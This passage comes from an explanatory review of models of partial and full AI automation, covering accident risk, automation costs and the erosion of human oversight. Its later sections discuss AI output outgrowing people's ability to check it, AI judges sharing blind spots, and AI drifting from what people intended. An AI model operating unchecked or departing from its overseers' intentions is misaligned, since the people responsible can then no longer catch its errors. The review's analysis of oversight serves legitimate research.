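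Srivastava and Sah also assume that the chance of harm is a convex function of automation, meaning that its slope never decreases, to guarantee that their solution is the cheapest one. This assumption alone rules out a peak in risk at partial automation, though it allows a dip. If the real curve does peak there, total cost may have two low points, one on each side, and a firm that changes its level of automation in small steps could settle at the worse one.

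Accident risk can be highest under partial automation. Suppose, with invented figures, that driving software fails once in every 1,000 trips. An attentive driver lets 10% of failures become crashes, and a driver who is allowed to look away lets 60% through. In a driverless car with equipment that brings it to a safe stop, 20% of failures become crashes. Crashes per million trips are then 100, 600 and 200. Risk falls again under full automation because the safe-stop equipment replaces the driver as a safeguard. Without that equipment, removing the driver would probably cause more than 600 crashes. Srivastava and Sah's scale can't represent this replacement because any loss of human control counts as a loss of protection.

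Their formula also leaves out the mistakes people make without AI, so it can't show whether automation is riskier than no automation. It also assumes that an organisation can improve the AI's failure rate and the quality of supervision separately, but the two are linked in the uncaught-error example. The failure rate falls by 60% between the early and middle stages, which should cut expected loss by 60% on Srivastava and Sah's assumptions. Expected loss instead rises by 140%, because people check less when the AI is better.

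### The Knight Capital calculation

Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that nearly ran out of capital on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had copied new trading code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. On the eighth, incoming orders triggered old code that no longer registered when an order was complete, so the server kept trading. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

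Srivastava and Sah put the loss at $440 million, the level of automation at 0.9 and the most that Knight could have lost at $500 million. They then solve

$440 million = chance of failure × 0.9 × $500 million

and conclude that the chance of failure was about 98% each time Knight deployed software.

One event can't support that conclusion. The left side of the formula should be the average loss over many deployments, but Srivastava and Sah use the loss from a single disastrous one. If Knight had deployed software 100 times and the other 99 deployments had gone well, the average loss would have been $4.4 million, and the same calculation would give a failure rate of about 1%. The 98% only reflects how close the actual loss came to the assumed maximum. With the SEC's figure of $460 million, the calculation gives an impossible probability of 102%.

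The 0.9 is also a problem because it scores the level of automation, while the formula requires the probability that a failure leads to harm. It also conflicts with Srivastava and Sah's own scoring rule, which rates a system on who makes the decisions, how hard it is for people to override them and how long failures go undetected, then takes the highest of the three ratings. A system that makes its own decisions scores 1 under that rule, however good its alarms are.

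These errors affect the advice. Srivastava and Sah estimate that stronger oversight would have reduced the expected loss to $74 million, a cut of 83% from the actual loss. That reduction comes almost entirely from their assumption that the chance of harm would fall from 0.9 to 0.15. They compare the benefit with an oversight cost of $1 million to $5 million a year and find an overwhelming case for spending the money. With a failure rate of 1% and one deployment a year, the saving would be $3.75 million a year, and the decision would be a close one. (A broker that deploys new code every week would still have a strong case.)

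People were supervising Knight's system, but the SEC's findings suggest they had little chance of stopping it in time. In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the fault. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Nothing stopped the orders automatically when Knight exceeded a trading limit. The SEC found that the firm's main risk monitor "relied entirely on human monitoring", but it didn't display the limits, and its reports fell behind when trading was heavy.

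The trading was automatic, but it had to be stopped manually. An automatic cut-off would have made the system safer by automating more of it. Srivastava and Sah's scale obscures this because anything that detects failures faster counts as a lower level of automation, even if it is a machine. The claim that harm grows with automation is therefore partly a matter of definition.

Faster intervention would also have reduced the severity of the harm, which the formula treats as fixed. If Knight's losses had grown at a constant rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that severity may vary with automation, and that the failure rate may too, since a firm that trusts its automated system may test new code less thoroughly.

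### Layers of protection in a process plant

Engineers in the chemical industry have calculated the combined risk of human and machine failures for decades. In *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, Wen (2023) applies two of their methods to a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could explode if the pressure rises too far. "AI" in this study mostly means conventional control equipment, such as automatic valves and emergency shutdown systems.

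The simpler method treats each safeguard as an independent layer, and an accident happens only if every layer fails:

| Layer | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Automatic pressure control | 1 in 100 |
| Operator responds to an alarm | 1 in 10 |
| Automatic safety system | 1 in 100 |
| Operator shuts the process down | 1 in 100 |

Multiplying these gives an accident probability of 10⁻⁷, or one in 10 million. Without the two human layers, it would be 10⁻⁴, or 1,000 times as high.

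Assuming independence is optimistic when the same operator may be responsible for both human layers. Suppose that 1% of the time the operator is too exhausted to do either job. The chance that both human layers fail rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and the accident probability rises to about 1.1 in a million, 11 times the earlier figure. The operator still reduces the accident probability by a factor of about 90, but assuming independence would put that factor at 1,000.

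Wen's other method allows for such dependence by using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Heat, noise, poor staffing and fatigue all affect the operator, while faults in sensors, power supplies and software affect the equipment. The accident probability is 7.62 × 10⁻⁶ when every input takes its lowest plausible value and 1.10 × 10⁻⁴ when every input takes its highest. These probabilities are 76 and 1,100 times the result for independent layers.

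Dependence explains only part of that gap, because Wen also changed the inputs. The layered calculation uses round figures from industry practice. The network uses equipment data, published human error rates and expert judgement, and some of its inputs are far more pessimistic. For example, the chance of a sensor failure is 10.5% to 21.5% in the network, whereas the chance of the whole automatic control system failing is 1% in the layered calculation. To isolate the effect of dependence, Wen would have had to run both methods on the same figures.

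Wen also compares these results with an earlier analysis of the same vessel that left out human intervention. Using the earlier analysis's component data, Wen calculates an accident probability of 8.15 × 10⁻⁴ over a year of operation, and concludes from the comparison that people do a great deal to compensate for equipment failures. The periods don't match, since the layered calculation starts from a disturbance that has already happened instead of covering a full year.

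A more serious fault is that the yearly failure probabilities behind this figure run backwards. The valve that controls the pressure has the highest failure rate of any component, at 1,500 failures per million hours, yet the table gives it only a two-in-a-million chance of failing within a year. At that rate a valve would fail about 13 times a year. The listed values equal

e^(−failure rate × 8,760 hours),

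which is the chance that a component gets through the year without failing. With the right values and no repairs, both the control system and the safety system would be almost certain to fail at some point in the year. The figure of 8.15 × 10⁻⁴ therefore says nothing useful about how safe the plant would be without people.

Even with perfect data, the layered method could never show that people make a plant more dangerous, because in this method a layer can stop an accident but can't cause one. Wen mentions the Boeing 737 Max accidents, in which an automatic system and the pilots worked against each other. Multiplying independent failure rates can't represent that kind of conflict.

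### Incidents that trigger further incidents

When an AI agent works on a long task, one mistake can lead to another. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit may then mislead it. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, work out when a supervisor should take over from such an agent and when the supervisor should hand the work back.

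In their simulations, incidents arrive at a rate of

baseline rate + (1 − checking effort) × effect of recent incidents.

In the model, incidents follow a Hawkes process, which is also used to model earthquake aftershocks. Each incident makes further incidents more likely, and this effect fades with time. Checking effort, which ranges from 0 to 1, stops mistakes from spreading but doesn't prevent the original ones.

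A simplified version shows why checking matters more when mistakes spread easily. If each incident triggers *k* others on average, and *k* is less than 1, the average total, including the original incident, is 1/(1 − *k*). Checking that halves *k* reduces this total from 2 to 1.3 if *k* starts at 0.5, and from 10 to 1.8 if it starts at 0.9.

In Yan and colleagues' model, a supervisor can switch between two modes. In one, a person directs the work with help from AI and decides how carefully to check it. In the other, the AI works alone with only a small automatic safeguard. The researchers trained a program by trial and error to decide when to switch, and scored it on project quality minus operating costs, switching costs and a penalty for instability.

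Switching between AI and human control scored better than staying in either mode. When the project started under AI control, switching scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for constant AI control. When it started under human control, switching scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for constant human control. Constant human control gave the steadiest progress and the best final quality but cost the most. Constant AI control cost the least and was the least stable, and switching fell between the two. In this model, partial automation therefore carries intermediate risk but scores best once costs are included. The comparison does not cover people working without AI, since the AI makes suggestions even in the human mode.

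The best policy for the supervisor isn't the safest one. When Yan and colleagues raised the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal value, the program cut the share of time under human control from 76% to 14% on projects that began under AI control. Incidents per project rose from 5.1 to 6.2, and the share of projects with at least three incidents in quick succession rose from 37% to 57%.

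Accident records can show fewer incidents in a more dangerous setting if the supervisor responds to the danger. When the researchers made incidents three times as contagious, the person's share of the time rose from 1% to 74%, and incidents per project fell slightly, from 5.6 to 5.1.

Some evidence suggests that real incidents cluster. Yan and colleagues studied records of coding agents and of AI agents performing multi-step tasks under conflicting goals. In both, a statistical model that included earlier incidents predicted later ones better than a model that didn't. The coding test covered only 52 incidents in 78 sessions, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. Clustering also doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next, since an unusually hard task could produce several mistakes independently. If difficulty is the cause, checking for the spread of errors would help less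 than assumed in the model.

The larger limitation is the simplified handover. In the model, the supervisor learns of each incident at once, a switch costs money but causes no accidents, and a person who takes over is immediately competent. At Knight Capital, by contrast, warnings arrived for 90 minutes without anyone recognising them, and staff then struggled to understand what the system was doing. Yan and colleagues accept that delays in detection would let incidents accumulate and might make continuous supervision more valuable.

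Partial automation could hardly have come out worse than both alternatives in their model, because a supervisor who switches optimally would choose never to switch if switching lowered the score. It can come out worst only if people choose badly or if an organisation commits to an arrangement in which handovers are dangerous.

### Assumptions and predicted risk

Models can predict a peak in accident risk when they follow an AI as it improves, but not when they hold the AI fixed and vary the amount of human control. None of them covers harm from interactions between cases, which might occur where driverless cars share roads with human drivers.

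| Model | Main assumptions | Predicted shape of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uncaught-error example | People miss a larger share of errors as the AI improves, and never spoil correct work | Rises, then falls; the team is never riskier than the same AI alone |
| *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, simplest version | A fixed reward for each correct result; effort is costly | Rises until people catch only half of the errors, then falls |
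| Qi and Wang, with accurate beliefs | The worker maximises successful projects; a failure does no harm | Failures per project rise until checking stops, then fall |
| Srivastava and Sah | The AI's failure rate is fixed; more automation makes harm more likely | Rises steadily with automation |
| Wen, independent layers | Each human action can stop an accident but can't cause one | Falls with every human layer |
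| Yan and colleagues | Incidents trigger others; checking limits their spread; handovers are safe | Lowest with constant human control, highest with AI alone, in between with switching |

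## Models of when partial automation pays

Sharing a task between people and AI is cheapest when the AI can do most of the work at low cost but the last few points of accuracy would cost more than they save in wages. Li and colleagues' March 2026 estimates support their case for lasting partial automation when a firm builds its own AI system, but undermine it when many firms share one.

### The rising cost of accuracy

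Li and colleagues study computer vision, AI that classifies images. A firm can make such a system more accurate by paying for more training data, longer training or a larger model, but each extra dollar improves accuracy less than the one before. To measure how quickly these gains shrink, they took a model already trained on general pictures and retrained it under 80 combinations of task difficulty, data and model size.

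When the task was to choose between two categories, an AI from a small training run could save 80% of the worker's time. Using four times the data and a hundred times the computing power raised that only to 91%. With 500 categories, the same increase raised the saving from 35% to 75%. A modest system therefore provides most of the benefit when the task is easy, but hard tasks need a large investment before AI is much use.

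In the model, the engineers who build a system cost about $2.14 million and maintenance costs $295,000 a year for five years, regardless of accuracy. These figures come from an IBM project that forecast demand rather than classifying images. Data and computing costs are additional and rise with accuracy.

Li and colleagues' price for computing looks too high. They assume a processor that performs 4 trillion operations per second, but their table of inputs lists 4 trillion per hour. At their listed training price, developing and retraining a model of the larger size would cost about $19 million, but with the per-second figure and their other inputs, it would cost about $118,000. If their results rest on the listed price, those results overstate the cost of going from partial to full automation.

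### How much work an imperfect AI saves

To turn accuracy into labour saved, Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*, entropy is

−Σ *p* ln *p*.

With two equally likely answers this comes to 0.69, and with 500 it comes to 6.2. The AI's prediction removes some of the uncertainty, and the worker then reduces it to the level people normally reach, which is above zero because people make mistakes. The share of labour saved is

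(uncertainty at the start − uncertainty after the AI) ÷ (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty people normally leave),

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the task starts at 0.69, the AI reduces that to 0.25, and people normally stop at 0.10. The AI has then done 0.44 of the 0.59 that needed doing, and saves about 75% of the labour.

The formula depends on the assumption that people's working time is proportional to the uncertainty they remove. The main evidence for this is the Hick–Hyman law, a finding from the 1950s that reaction time rises linearly with the entropy of a choice. But split-second laboratory choices are a weak guide to tasks like reading a mammogram, where checking an AI's all-clear can take as long as working without it. In such cases the formula overstates the savings from partial automation. Full automation involves no checking, so this error makes partial automation look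 better relative to full automation than it is.

### Choosing among three outcomes

In the model, a firm without AI pays only wages. A firm with AI pays

wages × (1 − visual share of the task × share of visual labour saved) + cost of the AI.

The firm picks the accuracy that makes this total smallest, or no AI. The table shows the choice for three firms whose task is entirely visual. The figures are invented and cover a system's whole life. The firms can buy an AI that saves 75% of the labour for $4 million, one that saves 95% for $5 million, or one that saves all of it for $8 million.

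| Wages without AI | Total with no AI | Total with 75% saved | Total with 95% saved | Total with 100% saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | **$3 million** | $4.75 million | $5.15 million | $8 million |
| $10 million | $10 million | $6.5 million | **$5.5 million** | $8 million |
| $100 million | $100 million | $29 million | $10 million | **$8 million** |

The small firm does best without AI, the middle one with partial automation and the large one with full automation. All three face the same technology at the same prices, but a larger firm can spread the cost of the AI over more labour. Partial automation is cheapest for firms with wage bills between about $5.3 million and $60 million.

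### Estimates for the American economy

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, using a US Department of Labor database of what each job involves. They surveyed 3,778 people about how often workers make mistakes in these tasks, and used the answers to set the accuracy an AI must reach. The respondents, whom they call domain experts, were online survey participants who said they knew the occupation. GPT-4o estimated how many separate judgements each task contains, how many answers each judgement allows and how much of the task is visual, and five researchers reviewed the estimates.

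If every firm has to build its own system, AI can profitably automate 10.8% of visual work, measured by pay. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

Sharing AI systems across firms shifts the balance from partial to full automation. The profitable share rises to 96.7% if one system serves every firm in an industry group, and to 99.6% if one serves the whole economy. In the economy-wide case, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 points, and partial automation falls to about 4% of the profitable total, from more than three-quarters when each firm builds its own system. Li and colleagues treat this case as an upper limit because firms do the same task in different ways. But they also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell language models to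 many firms at a price per use, so the case of a firm building alone is a poor guide to the long run.

Their "full automation" covers only the visual part of a task. A truck driver inspecting a vehicle also listens to the engine and feels the tyres, so a person would still do part of the inspection even if AI did all the looking. When firms in an industry group share systems, AI saves airport security screeners, who make simple visual judgements, 24% of their working time, nearly all through full automation. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on visual tasks and save only 6%, all through partial automation, because each task involves more than 250 categories.

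### When the qualities of tasks multiply

Li and colleagues analyze each task separately, which can mislead when one badly done task spoils the whole product. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which output depends on the qualities of the tasks multiplied together. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so automating one task leaves more time for the others.

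A simplified example has three tasks and a worker with one unit of time. Each task the worker does has a quality equal to the time spent on it, and each task a machine does has quality *q*.

| Tasks done by machine | Output | Best when *q* is |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3)³ = 0.037 | Below 0.148 |
| One | *q* × (1/2)² = 0.25*q* | 0.148 to 0.25 |
| Two | *q*² × 1 = *q*² | 0.25 to 1 |
| Three | *q*³ | Above 1 |

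A machine can be worth using even if it does the task worse than the worker did. Without machines, the worker achieves a quality of 0.33 on each of three tasks. If two machines with a quality of 0.3 take over two of the tasks, the worker can concentrate on the third, and output rises from 0.037 to 0.09. This is good for profit but may be bad for safety, because if one of the automated tasks is a safety check, that check gets weaker even though the product improves overall.

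The last machine needs a much higher quality to be worth using, because it replaces a worker who spends all their time on a single task and so achieves a quality of 1. Partial automation is therefore best over most of the range, but only because the example treats the worker as free. If the worker costs 0.05 in units of output, full automation is better once *q* passes about 0.94.

Machines can also be worth buying together but not separately. With *q* at 0.5, the first machine adds 0.088 to output and the second adds 0.125. If each costs 0.1, buying one loses money but buying both is profitable. A disappointing trial of partial automation may therefore mean that the firm automated too little.

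Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because good machines make the remaining human task more valuable. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take more care over strategy. Pay is harder to predict once full automation becomes a credible threat, because the lawyer's work may be worth more but the firm can threaten to replace the lawyer when negotiating pay.

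### From bottleneck to replacement

In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) models the same change across a whole economy. Each task has two steps that can't replace each other, but people and machines can replace each other within any step a machine can do. Under partial automation, machines can do only the first step.

Take a version in which the two steps count equally and output is

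2 ÷ (1/first step + 1/second step).

If people can supply one unit of the second step, raising the machines' work on the first from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 1.82. Raising it to 100 gives only 1.98, and no amount of machinery can push output past 2. Human work becomes the bottleneck, so wages rise and the workers' share of income approaches 100%.

Once machines can also do the second step, output grows in proportion to the number of machines, and the workers' share starts to fall towards zero. Growiec illustrates this change with photography, where Kodak employed about 145,000 people at its peak and a team of fifteen founded Instagram. This comparison overstates the support for the theory because Instagram makes neither cameras nor film.

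Partial automation can be very productive without being very profitable for employers, because scarce workers capture much of the gain. The higher their wages rise, the more a firm can save by automating the last step.

### Chains of adjacent steps

Whether partial automation pays also depends on the order of the steps in a job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and then check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps, with the person checking only the result of the last. For example, a data scientist might let AI fetch the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then read only the report.

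If the AI fails at any step, the person has to start the chain again. The expected time for a chain is

time to instruct and check the AI once ÷ (chance of success at step 1 × chance of success at step 2 × …).

Suppose, with invented figures, that three steps take 15 minutes each by hand, instructing and checking the AI takes 10 minutes, and the AI succeeds at each step 65% of the time.

| Arrangement | Expected time |
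|---|---|
| All three steps by hand | 45 minutes |
| AI does each step, with a check after every one | 46 minutes |
| AI does two steps as a chain, and the person does the third | 39 minutes |
| AI does all three as a chain, with one check | 36 minutes |

The person is slightly faster than the AI at every step, but the chain of AI steps is faster overall because it needs only one check. A firm that compared people and AI one step at a time would wrongly reject the chain.

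Long chains become worthwhile quite suddenly as AI improves, because a chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Demirer and colleagues expect small improvements in AI to change little until they lead a firm to reorganise the work. This would help explain the productivity J-curve, in which gains from a new technology arrive only after a costly adjustment.

Their evidence combines ratings of which steps AI could help with, records of what people use Anthropic's AI for, and a GPT model's guesses at the order of steps in each occupation. The steps that AI performs tend to be adjacent, and occupations where the steps AI could help with are scattered use it for fewer of them. In the most persuasive test, which compares similar steps in different occupations, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. This supports the account of where AI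 gets used, but it relies on the GPT model's ordering of steps, and the researchers didn't measure whether having AI do a chain of steps saves money.

The model also can't show whether full automation would be worthwhile, because it assumes that a person checks the end of every chain and catches every failure. If the checker in the example missed 10% of failures, 21% of chains checked only at the end would contain an error, compared with 15% of those checked at every step. The fastest arrangement would then be the least reliable of those that use AI for all three steps, and a firm in a hurry might skip even the final check.

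### Whether partial automation lasts

The case for a lasting phase of partial automation is that near-perfect accuracy stays expensive and some human steps remain essential. Automation has also been slow so far. Balsinde (2026), summarising work by the economists Jones and Tonetti, reports that about 2% of tasks have become automated each year since 1950. If that means 2% of the tasks still left to people, automating half of them takes about 34 years. But the figure covers the whole economy, so we can't infer from it how long people and machines will share any one task.

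Diminishing returns may only delay full automation, because AI keeps getting cheaper. For the firm with a $10 million wage bill in the earlier table, moving from 95% to full automation costs an extra $3 million and saves $0.5 million, so the extra cost would have to fall to a sixth of its current level to break even. Growiec cites an estimate that the cost of computing has fallen by 53% a year since 1940. At that rate, full automation would become the cheaper choice in less than two and a half years. At the slower fall in processor prices that Li and colleagues assume, about 18% a year, it would take nine years.

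Those dates are too early if most of the extra cost is wages for engineers and image labelers, which tend to rise. They are too late if one supplier can spread the cost over many customers, or if a general-purpose model already does the task well enough without special training.

Partial automation may also be less attractive than it looks in Li and colleagues' model. *Workflows and Automation* starts from the observation that doing one task can make a worker better at related ones. An accountant who prepares a client's books, for example, may give that client better advice. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related ones adds little output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, so a partly automated firm has a strong reason to finish.

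Whether partial automation lasts depends on why firms still need a person. If the only reason is that accurate AI is expensive, partial automation will probably end as firms share the cost and prices fall. It seems more likely to last in work that few firms have in common, such as identifying rare animals, and in jobs with a part that AI can't do at all.

### Steering AI towards collaboration

All these models take the available AI as given, but developers choose what kind to build. In an October 2026 essay, Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, argue that too much AI research aims to replace people and too little aims to work with them. They reject the idea that the technology itself makes full automation inevitable.

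People usually give an AI agent a task, go away and check the result later. Unger and Narayanan want agents that a person can steer throughout the work. Such an agent would have to respond fast enough to keep up a conversation and be a "white box", meaning that it shows its sources, assumptions and intermediate steps. They compare today's agents in many professions to an imaginary coding agent that produces finished programs without readable source code. Programmers could use such an agent but couldn't easily correct or build on its work.

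This proposal runs counter to chaining, which saves time by skipping checks on the intermediate steps. In the three-step example, checking every step is faster than the 36-minute chain only if better tools cut each round of instructing and checking from ten minutes to less than eight. That seems achievable, and the extra checks would catch more errors. But Unger and Narayanan offer a research programme rather than results, so nobody yet knows how much time their agents would save.

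A tool that fails to replace people doesn't automatically work well with them, so better collaboration needs deliberate design. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) goes further, claiming that failed automation tools interfere with human expertise and sometimes undermine it. The market may not correct this. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu thinks that businesses plan around automation tools because they expect developers to offer nothing else, while developers build those tools because they expect businesses to want nothing else. If he is right, some human-AI teams earn low profits because of the tools on sale, not because of a limit on what teams can do.

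Steering could also shorten the interim phase. A white-box agent has to learn from step-by-step records of how professionals work. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting such records to replace the people who produce them.

### Costs and benefits missing from the models

Li and colleagues hold the quality of the finished work constant. If an AI is less accurate than a human, a worker makes up the difference, and accuracy above the human level brings no extra return. Their model can't show whether the cheapest arrangement is also the riskiest, because it assumes that all three produce equally accurate work.

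Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal harm, since one rare failure can outweigh years of savings. In the earlier table, the firm with the $10 million wage bill saves $4.5 million through partial automation. If this also creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss is $10 million, more than twice the saving. But a firm worth $50 million can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50,000, and outsiders bear the rest. Adding such harms to the models wouldn't always count against partial automation, because full automation might make the same disaster even more likely.

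These models also leave out skill loss. In them, the worker who handles the cases that AI can't stays just as quick and accurate, however little practice they get. If that worker came to need twice as long, the same firm's total cost would rise from $5.5 million to $6 million with the AI that saves 95% of the labour, and from $6.5 million to $9 million with the one that saves 75%. The firm may lose more when the AI fails and nobody there can do the whole task any more.

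Some of the missing effects are benefits. Workers' corrections to an AI can help train better systems, including ones that other firms will use. A firm that counts only its own savings will invest too little in producing such data. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) compares the market with a planner who counts the benefits to everyone. When tasks depend on each other, the planner puts more machines into the tasks with the least data, and in numerical examples automation then proceeds faster than it would in the market. That result covers only output, so it doesn't establish that faster automation would be safer.

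## Models of how human oversight weakens over time

People who supervise AI may get worse at it over the years, because the AI takes over the work that taught them how to judge its output. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of partial automation around this problem. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work people can.) They argue that having AI do the work and people check it can't last by itself, because AI output grows faster than people's capacity to check it, so firms run more and more AI that nobody checks. On this account, the main danger of partial automation is that it turns into full automation before the AI is reliable enough.

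### The verification gap

The theory compares two costs for each task:

cost of automating = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge available to the AI)

cost of checking = expert's wage × time until errors come to light ÷ expert's experience.

The cost of automating each task falls as computing power and data grow. But more computing power doesn't lower any part of the cost of checking, because experience takes years to build and some errors take years to appear.

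A firm automates a task if that costs less than paying a person. It checks the result if checking costs no more than the firm is willing to spend on it, which is its verification budget. These two tests divide work into four zones.

| Zone | Cheaper to automate? | Checking affordable? | Likely arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | AI works and people check |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | AI works unchecked |
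| Human artisan | No | Yes | People work, and others can check them |
| Pure tacit | No | No | People work, and others have to trust them |

Catalini and colleagues suggest that chatbots and image generators succeeded early because a user can judge the result in seconds. More computing power moves tasks from the two lower zones into the two upper ones, and a loss of human experience moves tasks from the safe zone into the runaway zone.

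Catalini and colleagues measure the overall danger by taking the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and subtracting the share that people can afford to check. This difference, which they call the measurability gap, can understate the danger. Suppose AI can cheaply do 40% of tasks and people can afford to check 40%, but only 10% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet AI could be working unchecked on 30% of tasks. They acknowledge that the size of this runaway zone is what matters, but they still use the gap to predict how far AI will drift from what people want.

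The formula for the cost of checking also gives too high a figure when errors are slow to appear. The British mammogram study counted cancers that came to light over 39 months. The formula therefore puts the cost of checking an all-clear at 39 months of a radiologist's wages, divided by a measure of experience, although a second reading takes minutes. Catalini and colleagues defend the long period by arguing that somebody is responsible for a mistake for as long as it stays hidden. But the cost of that responsibility is the expected loss from the mistake, and one radiologist can be responsible for thousands of cases at once. Slow feedback does make it hard to learn whether checking works, but it doesn't make each check as expensive as the formula implies, so the runaway zone is probably smaller than the theory suggests.

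### How supervision could undermine itself

Catalini and colleagues describe three ways in which supervised AI erodes its own supervision. They call the loss of junior training the missing junior loop. Junior staff become expert checkers by doing routine work, and that is the work firms automate first. In the simpler version of the model,

yearly change in experience = hands-on work + simulated practice − (loss rate × current experience).

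Experience therefore settles at the total of work and practice divided by the loss rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that people in a profession spend 60% of their time on hands-on work and lose 10% of their experience a year. Their experience settles at 6. If AI cuts hands-on work to 15% of their time, experience eventually falls to 1.5 and checking costs four times as much. But the cost rises slowly. It is up 42% after five years and 90% after ten, so a firm could enjoy the savings for a long time before noticing the damage.

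The fourfold rise depends on the equation leaving out any experience gained from checking. A lawyer who corrects an AI's drafts all day surely learns something from them. If the people in the example spend the rest of their time checking, and they learn half as much from an hour of checking as from an hour of hands-on work, the cost of checking rises by 39% in the long run rather than 300%.

Wages could reverse the result. In an extension of the model, Catalini and colleagues let experts' pay rise faster than their experience. A more experienced checker then costs more per case, so a loss of experience would make checking cheaper. Less experienced checkers might miss more errors, but the cost formula doesn't include those errors.

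Experienced staff face what Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. When an expert corrects an AI, the correction becomes training data that helps the AI replace the expert. Refusing to take part achieves little, because a competitor with similar knowledge can sell it instead. The curse threatens experts' incomes more directly than safety. Catalini and colleagues point out that records of past errors also make checking cheaper. An AI that has absorbed an expert's judgement also needs less checking. Safety is at risk if the AI learns the common cases but not the rare ones, and the people who would have recognised the rare ones leave the profession.

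Firms, meanwhile, may gain from output that nobody checks. The model measures the resulting harm as

harmful output = amount of AI work × share unchecked × share that departs from what people intended.

A firm's verification budget depends on how much of this harm it has to pay for. A firm that bears a quarter of the losses, for example, saves money by skipping any check that prevents expected losses of less than four times the check's cost. Checking also produces tools and precedents that other firms can use, which gives each firm a reason to leave the checking to others.

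### Whether AI can do the checking

Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI checkers would solve the problem, even though their cost also falls with computing power, because an AI checker is likely to have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. A firm that relied on one would believe its output was safe while hidden errors accumulated.

Recent experiments confirm that AI models share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to pick the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. For two judges with the same error rate,

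chance that both are wrong = error rate² + correlation × error rate × (1 − error rate).

If each judge is wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.6% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in 4.8% of cases. When the first judge is wrong, the second is then right about 40% of the time, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

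Choosing a checker from another company may not help much. In the same experiment, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three models from Google did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors between models from one developer, but it also found more between models that were individually accurate, so the problem may grow as AI improves. Hossain and colleagues found far less overlap between leading models and weaker ones. But a checker also has to be accurate, since a vote among eleven models of mixed ability was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models alone reached 93.3%.

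In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested checking more directly, using 150 errors planted in AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a different model raised that to 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a more independent one.

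Another proposed remedy is to give the reviewer an outside statement of what the code should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without one, an AI reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Song's results offer little support for this. Reviewers that were also given the original requirements did no better overall, and the two weaker models scored slightly higher without them, though Song did not test whether that difference was statistically significant.

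People are not fully independent checkers either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors who work with AI, notes that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. In forecasting, however, people's errors seem to overlap less than AI models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters.

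Whether correlated checking does harm depends on what it replaces. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports and 100 contain errors. People have time to read only a quarter of the reports and catch 80% of the errors in those, so they catch 20. An AI checker that reads every report and catches 40% of the errors finds 40. But if this reassures the firm enough to triple its output, 180 errors get through, compared with 80 under human checking at the original output.

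In Catalini and colleagues' model, AI drifts from people's intentions at a rate that depends on the measurability gap multiplied by a sensitivity. AI checking shrinks the measured gap but multiplies the sensitivity by a penalty for correlated errors, so the equations don't settle whether it slows or speeds the drift. If the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, AI checking speeds the drift only if the penalty exceeds 5. They assume that the penalty is much larger than 1, but don't estimate it. If AI checking closes the measured gap completely, the penalty multiplies zero and the drift stops, which is the opposite of what they argue. Their warning makes sense only if the drift depends on the errors that checkers catch, not on the share of work that people or AI have checked.

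### When automation creates work to learn from

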